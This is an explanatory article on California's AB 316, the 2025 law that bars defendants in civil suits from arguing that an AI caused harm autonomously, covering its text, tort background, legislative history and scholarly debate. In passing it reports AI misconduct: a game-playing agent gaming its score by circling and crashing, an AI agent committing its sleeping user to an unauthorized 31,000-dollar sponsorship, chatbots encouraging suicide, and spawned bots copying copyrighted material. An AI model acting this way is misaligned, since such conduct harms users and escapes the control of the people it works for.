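# California's AB 316 (2025): the law barring "the AI acted autonomously" as a defense in civil suits

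## What the law says and how it was passed

Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) is a California law about civil lawsuits over harm involving artificial intelligence. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own (the autonomy defense). For example, if a hospital's diagnostic software misreads a scan, the hospital cannot argue that it owes nothing because no one on its staff told the software to make the mistake.

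The law does not create a new right to sue, and the patient still has to prove a case against the hospital under existing rules. In *AB 316* (2025), its analysis for a June hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that plaintiffs must establish every element of their claims and that defendants may still offer evidence to rebut them.

### The text of section 1714.46

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has three subsections. Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as an "engineered or machine-based system" that may vary in its autonomy and can infer from its input what outputs to produce, for explicit or implicit objectives. Those outputs must be capable of influencing "physical or virtual environments." Legislators took this wording from AB 2885, a 2024 statute that gave California's codes a uniform definition of AI.

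The definition is very broad. It sets no minimum level of autonomy, so even a system that does little without human direction can qualify. It covers robot arms as well as chatbots, since the environment may be physical or virtual. In *AB 316* (2025), its May analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the range runs from search engines and social media algorithms to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The main limit is the word "infer." The committee contrasted machine-learning systems, which learn the relation between inputs and outputs from data, with traditional automation, which follows a prewritten program and produces a predictable result. An ordinary spreadsheet formula presumably falls outside the definition. Some cases will be harder to classify, but they may not matter much in practice, because a defendant whose software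 follows fixed rules has little reason to call it autonomous.

Subsection (b) contains the bar, which applies in an action against a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that the plaintiff alleges caused the harm. Because an allegation is enough, the bar takes effect before anyone has shown what the system did. The argument it targets is that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." Such a claim "shall not be a defense," which deprives it of legal effect, and a defendant "may not assert" it, which forbids the defendant even to make the argument.

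Section 1714.46 does not define "developed," "modified," or "used," but each has a fairly natural reading. A company that trains a model has developed it. A company that further trains another firm's model on its own data has modified it. "Used" is the broadest category and includes any business or person that deploys a system, such as an employer that screens job applicants with AI. The law firm LCW, in *AB 316* (2025), told its public-agency and nonprofit clients that employers may face liability for discrimination or other harms that employees and applicants trace to such tools. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), cited a Senate Appropriations Committee estimate that state and local agencies could face more civil liability and higher insurance costs to the extent that they use AI. The statute does not limit "used" to organizations, so it appears to cover private individuals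 too.

An "or" joins the verbs, so the law covers a defendant to whom any one of them applies. If a developer and a deployer are sued together, neither can blame the system. But the verbs refer only to the particular AI that the plaintiff holds responsible. If a self-driving taxi and a truck collide and the taxi's passenger sues the truck driver, subsection (b) does not stop the driver from blaming the taxi's software, because he neither built nor used it.

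Subsection (c) lists what a defendant may still present. Paragraph (c)(1) allows "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability," and (c)(2) allows other evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity." The Senate added both paragraphs late in the bill's passage, after industry groups objected that courts might read (b) to exclude all evidence about an AI system. The terms in both paragraphs and the argument that (b) forbids come from general tort law.

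### The tort rules behind the bar

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can seek compensation. California Civil Code section 1714 sets the general rule that people are responsible for their willful acts and for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill." The second half of that rule is the basis of negligence. To win a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that damage resulted.

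The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of March 25, 2025, illustrated these elements with a hypothetical company, XYZ Corp., that makes AI navigation software for autonomous vehicles. The news organization CalMatters reproduces the analysis in its record of the bill, *AB 316* (2025). In the example, XYZ Corp. skips several recommended safety protocols to save money and does not adequately test how the software handles construction zones. When a vehicle running the software encounters an unmarked road closure, the AI misreads the data and accelerates instead of stopping, and the vehicle severely injures a pedestrian.

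Duty is easy to establish here because a company that sells navigation software owes the public reasonable care in designing it. The company breached that duty by testing its product too little, because a reasonable software company would have tried it on road closures before selling it. The damage is the pedestrian's medical bills, lost wages, and pain and suffering.

Causation has two parts. The breach must be an actual cause of the injury, which in California means a substantial factor in bringing it about. The committee reasoned that the crash would not have happened without the defective software. The breach must also be a proximate cause, meaning that the link between the carelessness and the injury is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. This depends largely on foreseeability, whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated this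 kind of harm. XYZ could have, because roads close all the time. Foreseeability also bears on breach, since conduct is careless only if it creates an unreasonable and foreseeable risk of harm. A defendant who shows that nobody could have anticipated the harm therefore weakens the plaintiff's case on both breach and proximate cause.

An actual cause may not be a proximate one if something else intervenes. If a contractor leaves a trench open beside a sidewalk and a pedestrian stumbles into it in the dark, the contractor is liable, because a fence would have prevented exactly that accident. If a stranger deliberately shoves the pedestrian in, the open trench is still an actual cause, but a court may decide that the shove was a superseding cause, meaning a later, independent event that relieves the contractor of liability. The more foreseeable the later event was, the weaker the argument that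 it was a superseding cause.

The autonomy defense puts the AI in the place of the stranger. XYZ would concede that its software was in the vehicle, and perhaps even that its testing was poor, but argue that the AI's own decision to accelerate came between the testing and the crash. According to the Judiciary Committee, the AI's autonomy could defeat the pedestrian's claim entirely only if a court treated it as an independent cause, which breaks the causal chain between the company's conduct and the injury. Under AB 316, the pedestrian must still show flaws in XYZ's design or testing. If she does, the committee wrote, she wins whatever the AI "decided."

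Under strict liability, California holds a manufacturer, distributor or retailer liable for injuries caused by a defective product, even if the injured person can't prove carelessness. The defect may be in how the item was made, in its design, or in a failure to warn of a known danger. Courts judge a design by whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. The pedestrian would have to show that XYZ was a commercial supplier, that the software's inability to cope with closures was a design defect under either test, and that the defect caused her injuries.

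XYZ could also raise an autonomy defense here, again by disputing causation. It would argue that the AI's independent action caused the crash, not a defect. The Judiciary Committee saw another obstacle to the pedestrian's claim, one that AB 316 does not address. Strict liability of this kind applies to products, and it was unclear whether AI is one. When a bereaved family sued the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida over a teenager's suicide, the company argued that it provided a service and that product liability does not cover intangible content. It did not raise an autonomy defense, and the committee knew of no American case in which a defendant had.

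An employer is generally liable for harm that its employees cause in the course of their work, but not outside it. The Privacy Committee asked whether the owner of a "rogue" AI would similarly claim that the system had exceeded its role, but did not answer the question. Such a claim looks very close to saying that the AI acted autonomously, and a court could well treat it as the same barred defense.

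Subsection (c) refers to affirmative defenses. An affirmative defense is a ground for avoiding or reducing liability that the defendant must raise and prove, such as that the plaintiff sued after the legal deadline. It differs from a simple denial, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff has not proved an element of the claim. Subsection (c)(1) blurs this difference by listing evidence about causation among the affirmative defenses, although the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove causation in a negligence case.

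Comparative fault divides responsibility for one harm by percentage. XYZ might argue that the vehicle's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override. If the jury agreed, it could assign, say, 30 percent of the fault to the manufacturer and 70 percent to XYZ. California uses "pure" comparative fault, so a plaintiff who was mostly to blame for her own injury can still recover damages for the rest. In some cases, including those involving strict product liability, a plaintiff may collect the full sum from any one of the parties at fault, regardless of that party's percentage.

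### From introduction to signature

The bill's author, Maggy Krell, is a Democrat who represents Sacramento and nearby communities in the 6th Assembly District (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*). She introduced AB 316 on January 24, 2025. The first version covered only defendants who "developed or used" AI and had no subsection (c) (LegiPlex, *California Assembly Bill AB316 Latest Draft*, 2025). Krell's April 28 amendments added "modified." Without that word, companies that adapt a model someone else built could have disputed whether they had "developed" it, though many of them would have "used" the AI anyway.

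The bill met almost no resistance in the votes, which LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records as follows.

| Date in 2025 | Body | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| March 25 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| May 6 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–2 |
| May 19 | Assembly floor | 70–1 |
| June 24 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| August 29 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7–0 |
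| September 8 | Senate floor | 38–0 |
| September 9 | Assembly floor, agreeing to the Senate's amendments | 78–0 |

Lowenthal and McKinnor cast the only two votes against the bill in the Privacy Committee. Lowenthal then voted for it on the Assembly floor, where McKinnor was the only member to vote against it. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the staff analysis for the final Assembly vote, names both members but gives no reason for their votes.

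From June to August the bill was before the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews what legislation will cost the state. The committee called the cost unknown but potentially significant. It reasoned that removing a defense may make plaintiffs more likely to win and so encourage additional lawsuits. Each day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time. This concern is hard to reconcile with the Privacy Committee's view that the autonomy defense was theoretical and would probably have failed anyway. If that view is right, removing the defense should change the outcome of few cases, and any additional suits would come mostly from plaintiffs who overestimate how much the law helps them. Neither committee had cases from which to estimate the effect.

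The Senate added subsection (c) on September 2, six days before its floor vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2025, and it became Chapter 672 of that year's statutes. The codified text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is identical to the chaptered bill and has no clause on harms that occurred before the law took effect.

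## The case for the bar, the industry's objections and the September 2025 amendment

When Krell introduced AB 316, committee staff knew of no American defendant who had raised the autonomy defense, so her case for the bill was mostly about the future. In her statement for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), she argued that AI was already replacing human intelligence in some tasks and that the harm would get worse as companies raced each other. She wanted companies to vet AI products before using them and some legal entity to be responsible when an AI broke the law. On the day Newsom signed the bill, the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell released a statement in which she cited cases where AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide."

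Two outside groups sponsored the bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego School of Law, litigates and lobbies on behalf of children. The Organization for Social Media Safety campaigns against social media's harms to young people. Both groups drew heavily on the history of social media in their arguments.

### The supporters' case

The supporters' simplest argument is that an AI system can't pay damages. It has no bank account or liability insurance, as Ed Howard pointed out to Newsom in the Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter of September 10. If a court accepted that the AI alone had caused an injury, nobody would be left to pay for it. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software misses a tumor. If the hospital and the developer could both blame the software, the patient would bear the whole loss, even if the developer had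 skimped on testing and the hospital had ignored warnings.

The defense would also weaken the incentive to be careful. People who make or use other machines take precautions partly because they expect to pay for any damage, and the Institute saw no reason to treat AI differently. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) makes a similar argument about immunity from lawsuits in general, saying that it relieves people of the responsibility to take care and makes the injured absorb losses that others caused.

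The Institute compared an AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog. The comparison fits AB 316's bar on the autonomy defense, since a dog acts on its own and its owner can still be liable. But it could make the law seem broader than it is. Courts have applied strict liability to owners of dangerous animals, as the Privacy Committee noted, and AB 316 does not impose it on owners of AI, so the Institute was right to write "negligent."

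The Institute's best example of what a defendant might argue is the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died by suicide. A coroner found that social media algorithms had pushed harmful material to her that she had not requested. According to the Institute, AI writes such algorithms and keeps rewriting them to hold each user's attention. A platform could therefore argue, perhaps truthfully, that no employee chose what she saw. AB 316 would bar that defense in California, but her family would still have to prove that the platform was careless in designing or supervising the system.

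The Institute also cited Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. It argued that courts had misread the law for decades, and that companies neglected children's safety because they did not expect to be held liable for the consequences. The parallel is imperfect because courts did grant platforms protection under Section 230, whereas no court was known to have accepted an autonomy defense.

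The sponsors' argument about delay is stronger. By the Institute's count, courts took 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability rules as a corner store, and 20 years to work out how negligence and public nuisance law apply to social media companies. In California, the median appeal adds about a year and a half to the time taken by the trial. The Organization for Social Media Safety wrote that the public could not wait decades while "Big Social" tried out new theories.

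Those long periods cover many disputed questions in many courts, so they are a poor guide to how long one weak argument would survive. But a weak argument can still help a defendant until an appellate court rejects it. The defendant can file motions based on it and appeal if they are denied, and an injured person who needs money soon may accept a smaller settlement to avoid the wait. This is probably the best answer to the objection that the bill is pointless because the defense would have failed anyway.

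The Institute also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others who fear that AI could end human life, as well as a statement signed by more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers. This adds little to the case for AB 316, because no court could compensate anyone after such a catastrophe. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing long before the possible harm does.

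Labor unions, a nurses' association and consumer groups also backed the bill. So did Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent plaintiffs and so have an interest in removing a defense.

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the civic group California Common Cause, supported AB 316 but called it a "small step" in its letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee. CITED wanted California to build a full liability regime for AI, and it stressed that this bill did not lighten the plaintiff's burden of proof or make a case easier to prove. CITED's account is more accurate than some of the Institute's rhetoric about making companies pay. Under AB 316, a patient who can't find out why the software missed her tumor may still be unable to show that anyone was careless.

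### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Supporters could point to one real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Rivers (2024) decided as a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal handles small claims quickly and informally.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already traveled could still get the lower rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply also linked to a page of the website with the opposite rule, that the policy did not apply once travel was complete.

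Moffatt bought a ticket there and, a few days later, a ticket back, which together cost a little over 1,600 Canadian dollars. An Air Canada employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days. In February 2023, an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but noted that it had also linked to the correct page. The two sides could not agree, and Moffatt claimed $880.

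Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada replied that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. It relied on terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal a copy. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot."

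Rivers called this "a remarkable submission." He wrote that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the cost of the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

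The decision is a weaker example of the autonomy defense than supporters made it sound. The Senate Judiciary Committee, quoting a BBC article, reported that the airline had called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In the decision, those words are Rivers's summary of what the airline was "in effect" arguing, and he complained that the airline never explained this position. The argument he attributes directly to the airline is broader and has little to do with machines, since it would also excuse Air Canada for what a human agent told a customer on the phone.

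It is also unclear whether the chatbot met California's definition of AI. Rivers noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the system. It may have followed a fixed script, in which case section 1714.46 would not have covered it.

The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, so it does not bind California courts, and lawyers disagreed about how much weight it deserved even in Canada. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called it a milestone, although he saw it as an incremental extension of older law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal discussion list, described it as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, but expected many similar disputes to follow. Business Law Today acknowledged that it was not a court decision but called it a helpful reminder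 that companies remain liable for their AI tools.

The result offers some support to both sides of the debate over AB 316. A large company was willing to make something like the barred argument over a few hundred dollars, which suggests that others might try it when millions are at stake. But the tribunal rejected the argument in a single paragraph, without a statute like AB 316. The Privacy Committee more or less accepted this when it described the bill as codifying what Rivers had found "obvious."

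The Institute also cited Glimpse AI, which offers companion chatbots. After one of its chatbots urged a user to die by suicide, the company declined to restrict such conversations, saying this would be "censorship" of the AI's "language and thoughts." That resembles blaming the machine, but it was a public reply to a researcher's complaint, not a legal defense.

### The industry's objections

TechNet, a network of technology executives, was the only registered opponent at the bill's first hearing in March 2025. By the May hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group Chamber of Progress had joined it.

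TechNet mainly feared that the bill would impose strict liability in practice. Its letter to the Privacy Committee argued that the bar would eliminate arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error, and so invite frivolous suits over any harm connected to AI. The committee's staff replied that the bill left the basis of liability unchanged and removed only a "theoretical defense."

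The staff were right about what a plaintiff must prove. Suppose XYZ Corp., the navigation company in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's example, had tested its software on every kind of road closure a reasonable company would think of, and the software still accelerated a vehicle into one. An injured pedestrian would lose her negligence claim because XYZ was not careless, although she would win under a rule of strict liability for any AI harm.

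Still, TechNet's worry had some basis in the bill as it stood that spring. XYZ's best evidence of care might be that nobody could have anticipated the failure. In its March analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, the Assembly Judiciary Committee predicted that defendants would argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose." A judge who took that sentence literally might have kept XYZ's evidence from the jury. The company would then have had trouble defending itself however careful it had been, which would have been close to strict liability. The disagreement was therefore about how broadly courts would read the bar, which the text did not yet settle.

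TechNet also complained that the bill put developers and users under the same liability without explaining how courts should determine causation and fault when several companies contributed to one system. This is true, but the bill did not have to explain it, because California courts already divide fault among defendants. A defendant barred from blaming the AI can still argue that another defendant was at fault.

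Chamber of Progress argued that the bill was premature because California was still debating how to divide responsibility among developers of foundation models (general-purpose systems on which others build products), the companies that build those products, and users. AB 316, it wrote, "puts the cart before the horse," because it limited what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. The objection has some merit. AB 316 leaves open, for instance, whether AI counts as a product, which probably matters more to most plaintiffs than the autonomy defense does. But it is hard to see how any answer to these larger questions would justify letting a company escape liability by blaming its own software.

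The Privacy Committee's staff wrote that the opponents had not explained what good it would do to let a defendant blame its tool, and asked, "What recourse would injured plaintiffs have?" Neither trade group's letter to the committee contains an answer. An opponent could fairly have replied that a company which took every reasonable precaution should not have to pay for an accident nobody could foresee. But that argument is about whether the company was careless, and a careful company can make it without claiming that the AI acted by itself.

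Both groups warned about investment. Chamber of Progress predicted "a flood of torts" against AI companies and said this would endanger an industry that pays more than $20 billion a year in California taxes. TechNet thought that "heightened and unpredictable liability for every AI-driven action" might discourage companies from researching AI or adding it to their products. The staff wrote that it was not clear why the bill would stifle innovation. The tax figure measures the industry's size but doesn't show how much of it would leave or shrink because of AB 316. The Organization for Social Media Safety countered that ordinary liability law had kept products safe while "reliably fostering innovation," but it had no more data on AI than its opponents did.

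The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) gave some support to the prediction of more lawsuits. The committee put the cost of a court day at $10,500, or about $105,000 for ten days, and warned that costs could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars if the law added more than ten days. California does not fund its courts according to workload, so extra cases would tend to delay other cases and would put pressure on the state's General Fund to pay for more staff.

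The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted that the bar would reduce litigation because defendants would not file motions about the autonomy defense, fight over the evidence for it or appeal when it failed, and would have one less reason to delay settling. The Institute also expected fewer injuries, which would raise tax revenue and lower public health spending. It called these benefits "predictably enormous" but gave no figures.

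The two predictions are compatible, because the committee was thinking about the number of suits and the Institute mainly about the length of each. Suppose California courts would have heard 100 AI injury cases at ten days each, or 1,000 court days. If the bar shortens each case by one day, the total falls to 900 days and the courts save about $1 million. But if it also leads to 12 more cases at nine days each, the total rises to 1,008 days and the courts save nothing. The Institute's prediction is as doubtful as the committee's, since it assumes that defendants would otherwise have spent time on the autonomy defense.

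### The September 2 amendment

By June, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had narrowed their complaint. In a joint letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, they wrote that they understood the aim of stopping defendants from absolving themselves by claiming an AI acted autonomously. But they feared courts would read the bill to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to "causation, foreseeability of harm, and the comparative fault of other parties."

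Such evidence could be very important. A hospital might want to show that its software read the scan correctly but a doctor overlooked the result, or that the developer concealed a known flaw. In either case, the hospital has to explain what the AI did, and a plaintiff's lawyer might object that this amounts to blaming the AI.

The committee's staff answered in its analysis that defendants could still rebut the plaintiff's case, but a judge could have read the bill differently. On September 2 the Senate wrote this assurance into the bill by adding subsection (c), which protects all three kinds of evidence that the joint letter had named. The amendment also addressed much of TechNet's earlier concern about strict liability, since a company that may present evidence on foreseeability can still try to show that it took reasonable care.

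Staff described the amendment as a clarification, which implies they thought the bill already allowed this evidence. Yet the California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the staff analysis for the final Assembly vote, still included the old sentence about barring the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably. The legislative record is therefore less clear on foreseeability than subsection (c), and it is open to dispute how much of the barred argument the amendment allows again.

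It is unclear whether the industry groups dropped their opposition. The Children's Advocacy Institute wrote to Newsom that the Senate's amendments had "removed opposition to the bill." But in the CalMatters record, the Senate floor analysis of September 3 still lists TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents and repeats their June objection, with no mention that the amendment had addressed it. The August 30 analysis there has the same names and objection, and Senate staff verified the list on September 2, the day of the amendment, so they may have carried the entry over before either group had time to respond.

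Later records do not settle whether TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce dropped their opposition. The analysis for the final Assembly vote repeats TechNet's original objection about strict liability but does not list positions. An undated list on CalMatters shows both groups opposed, along with Chamber of Progress, which had been missing from the Senate's lists since June. Neither group appears to have announced a change of position. The Institute was asking for a signature, so it had a reason to present the bill as uncontroversial. But its account is plausible, because the groups had obtained the protection they asked for and no legislator voted against the bill afterward. The groups may well have stopped fighting the bill without formally withdrawing their opposition.

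## Tort scholars on whether machine autonomy weakens human liability

The Privacy Committee's staff wrote that the autonomy defense would probably fail. Legal scholars disagree on the wider issue. Some think judges can handle AI harm with existing rules, while others think an autonomous system can make harm so hard to trace to a human decision that injured people will lose cases they should win.

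Scholars seem to have written little about AB 316 itself. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, discusses the law in one paragraph, and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites it in a footnote. Most of the other arguments predate the bill or concern AI liability in general, so they apply to section 1714.46 only by inference.

### Whether existing tort law is enough

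Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, offers a "qualified defense" of negligence as the main source of liability for foundation models. Because these models have so many uses, they can cause harm in ways that more specialized rules miss. For example, the duty to take reasonable care can cover a model that causes an accident while its developer is still using it in-house, or one that thieves steal because the developer stored it carelessly. Product liability would not cover either case, because it generally requires a commercial sale or distribution.

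Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence takes better account of a model's benefits to the public than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a developer might have to pay for every accident but could not charge for all the good its model did for strangers. It might therefore withhold useful features even when their benefits outweighed the risks.

He finds two gaps in negligence law, neither of which depends on the machine's autonomy. The first is the lack of a general duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm. Suppose a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The customer has lost money but was not physically injured, and negligence law imposes a duty to avoid such harm only in narrow circumstances. The developer may therefore not be liable for negligence. AB 316 presumably would not help this customer, because the developer can win by denying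 that it had a duty, without mentioning autonomy.

The second gap concerns proof. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan thinks the family should not have to produce further evidence that the developer was careless. The family could probably find some, but the search would cost money and reduce what they could expect from a settlement.

Ramakrishnan wants judges to close both gaps. They would recognize a duty not to carelessly release AI agents whose acts would be crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. They would also let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. He is therefore partly defending a version of negligence that courts have not yet adopted. The second change would also bring negligence closer to strict liability, especially in a stronger form he mentions, which would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.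 He concedes that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, so he also wants the government to regulate AI before it causes harm.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, has more faith in existing law and would rather let judges apply general rules about fraud, injury and contract case by case. He argues that new technologies since the printing press have provoked wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. He thinks legislators can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write detailed rules for it, and that the largest companies are best placed to influence those rules.

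Dickinson would presumably consider AB 316 unnecessary, but it comes closer to his ideal than most AI statutes do. He wants legal change to be "rare, modest, and general." AB 316 mostly confirms that the general rules still apply, and it does not tell anyone how to build an AI system.

Judges can develop the law only by deciding cases, and Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, noted in Drexel News Blog's *Q+A* (2025) that most current AI tort disputes settle before a judge rules on them. Guidance may come sooner from the American Law Institute (ALI), a body of lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the common law often influence courts. ALI's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes a project, which the institute's council approved in October 2024, to derive principles for AI from existing tort doctrine. The principles will not bind any court. Ramakrishnan is participating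 in the project.

### Foreseeability

The autonomy defense is most plausible when an AI does something no one expected. Lior (2024) answers it most directly in *Holding AI Accountable*, which divides AI risks into three groups. In a capability failure, the system malfunctions, and she thinks the resulting harm is usually foreseeable. In misuse, the system works as planned but a person uses it with bad intentions, so a human is clearly to blame. The hard cases are alignment failures, in which an AI pursues a different goal from the one people gave it.

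The Privacy Committee's analysis cites a well-known example from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. He was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing game. It learned to drive in circles, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than winning the race. Few people would have predicted that specific behavior, but it is now well known that a system trained to maximize a score may find a harmful shortcut.

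Whether such a failure is foreseeable therefore depends on how generally a court describes it. Lior argues for a general description because AI companies know that alignment failures are an inherent risk of the technology and sell it anyway. If courts required them to have foreseen the specific failure, the companies could use the alignment problem to escape liability altogether. Her approach requires no new rule, because the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, leaves the level of generality to the "judgment and common sense" of whoever decides the facts.

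This is a good answer to the claim that an AI's decision was a superseding cause, since a foreseeable decision is much less likely to count as one. But almost every AI accident is foreseeable if it is described generally enough, and foreseeability then no longer separates the cases where a company should pay from those where it should not. Lior defends the general description on grounds of fairness and deterrence, but a jury using its common sense could still prefer a narrower one. A company that knows only that an AI might go wrong somehow also does not know which precautions to take. A plaintiff would still have to show what a reasonable company would have done differently.

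### Control and causation

The Privacy Committee quoted a 2020 article on AI and autonomy by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman. Chesterman argues that humans write the law, enforce it and are its main subjects, and that corporations fit this system because humans create them and oversee their daily operations. "True autonomy of AI systems challenges that paradigm," he wrote. The committee added that an AI might someday do things that its owner did not want and that no one could trace to a human design choice. It thought AB 316 could make a difference in such cases.

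But humans create AI systems too, so the only difference left in Chesterman's comparison with corporations is the lack of daily oversight. That difference may help the plaintiff, because a company that lets a dangerous system run unsupervised may be careless for doing so.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), by the business researcher Mukherjee and the marketing professor Chang, explains more specifically how attempts to trace causes fail. It describes systems whose behavior is partly random, changes as the user interacts with them, and adapts to new situations. A user who asks such a system for a research report sets the goal, but the system decides which sources to trust and how to weigh them. The user doesn't control the method, and the developer can't predict it. Nobody can reliably separate the human's contribution to the finished report from the machine's. Mukherjee and Chang conclude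 that tort law should stop trying to trace causes in such cases and adopt strict liability or no-fault compensation, with rules for particular industries.

That inference is stronger for copyright, which the same article discusses, than for negligence. A court may need to know which parts of a report came from a person to decide who wrote it, but whether a company was careless depends on what the company did and whether better conduct would have prevented the harm. If a company releases an untested navigation system and testing would have revealed the fault, the plaintiff can win without separating the human and machine causes of the crash. AB 316 likewise prevents defendants from using that separation as a complete defense, but it creates no compensation scheme for victims who can't prove carelessness.

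*Operational Agency*, a companion article by Mukherjee and Chang (2026), describes autonomy as a "shield" for the people behind an AI. In its example, a user asks a system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No one can sue the bots because they are not legal persons. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction. The user may also escape vicarious liability (liability for someone else's wrong), because in copyright it depends on the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The developer can point out that the product has many lawful uses.

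Mukherjee and Chang would have courts examine the AI system for evidence about the humans involved. Courts would treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the level of care. The safety features are useful evidence because someone chose them. The other two are more doubtful, since a system may predict a result that its developer never considered.

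The CreatorBot example is also of limited use for ordinary injury cases. Direct copyright infringement requires a deliberate act of copying, which the user never performed, whereas a person can be negligent by failing to take a precaution. AB 316 probably would not apply to the example anyway, because copyright claims arise under federal law and a California statute cannot remove a defense to them.

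An employer is generally not liable for an employee's "frolic," in which the employee abandons the work for his own purposes. Lior argues that an AI can't go on a frolic because it exists only to carry out the tasks people gave it. She concludes that its principal (the person or company it acts for) remains responsible even when the AI does those tasks badly. She would identify the principal as whoever was best able to monitor and direct the system, usually the developer early in the system's development and more often the operator later.

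Yao disagrees, arguing that when an AI replaces its user's goal with a different one, it has gone on a "computational frolic" and the user is no longer responsible for it. Yao would instead hold the developer liable for designing a system that could depart so far from the user's goal without checking with anyone.

Lior's position is closer to the existing rule, because an AI has no personal business to pursue. Yao's main example, a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, also does not need the idea of a frolic. The user is the victim, and no one seeks to hold him liable for the chatbot's conduct toward someone else. The claim against the developer depends entirely on the defective design.

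The idea would matter more if a business deployed an AI that injured a customer. But the Privacy Committee raised the same question about "rogue" AI, and a court might treat the argument as the barred defense. Yao describes AB 316 as barring autonomy only as a "standalone defense," which may leave room for it within a larger argument about control, though the statute does not use the word "standalone."

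### Dividing the fault

Yao agrees with Lior that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class and that this helps establish a duty of care. But foreseeability does not settle how to divide fault when a user, a deployer and a developer all contributed. Yao writes that AB 316 rejects autonomy as a complete excuse but also leaves this question open.

Yao would answer it by finding the step at which the AI departed from what the user had authorized. In one of the cases, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

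Yao compares Heyneman, who chose the goal but not the method, to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Under this comparison, most of the responsibility may belong to the company that let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would bear a share if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts.

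The comparison explains why Heyneman might not be liable, but not why the developer would be. A careless human contractor pays damages, but an AI can't, so the plaintiff has to sue the developer and needs a separate ground for doing so, such as a defective design.

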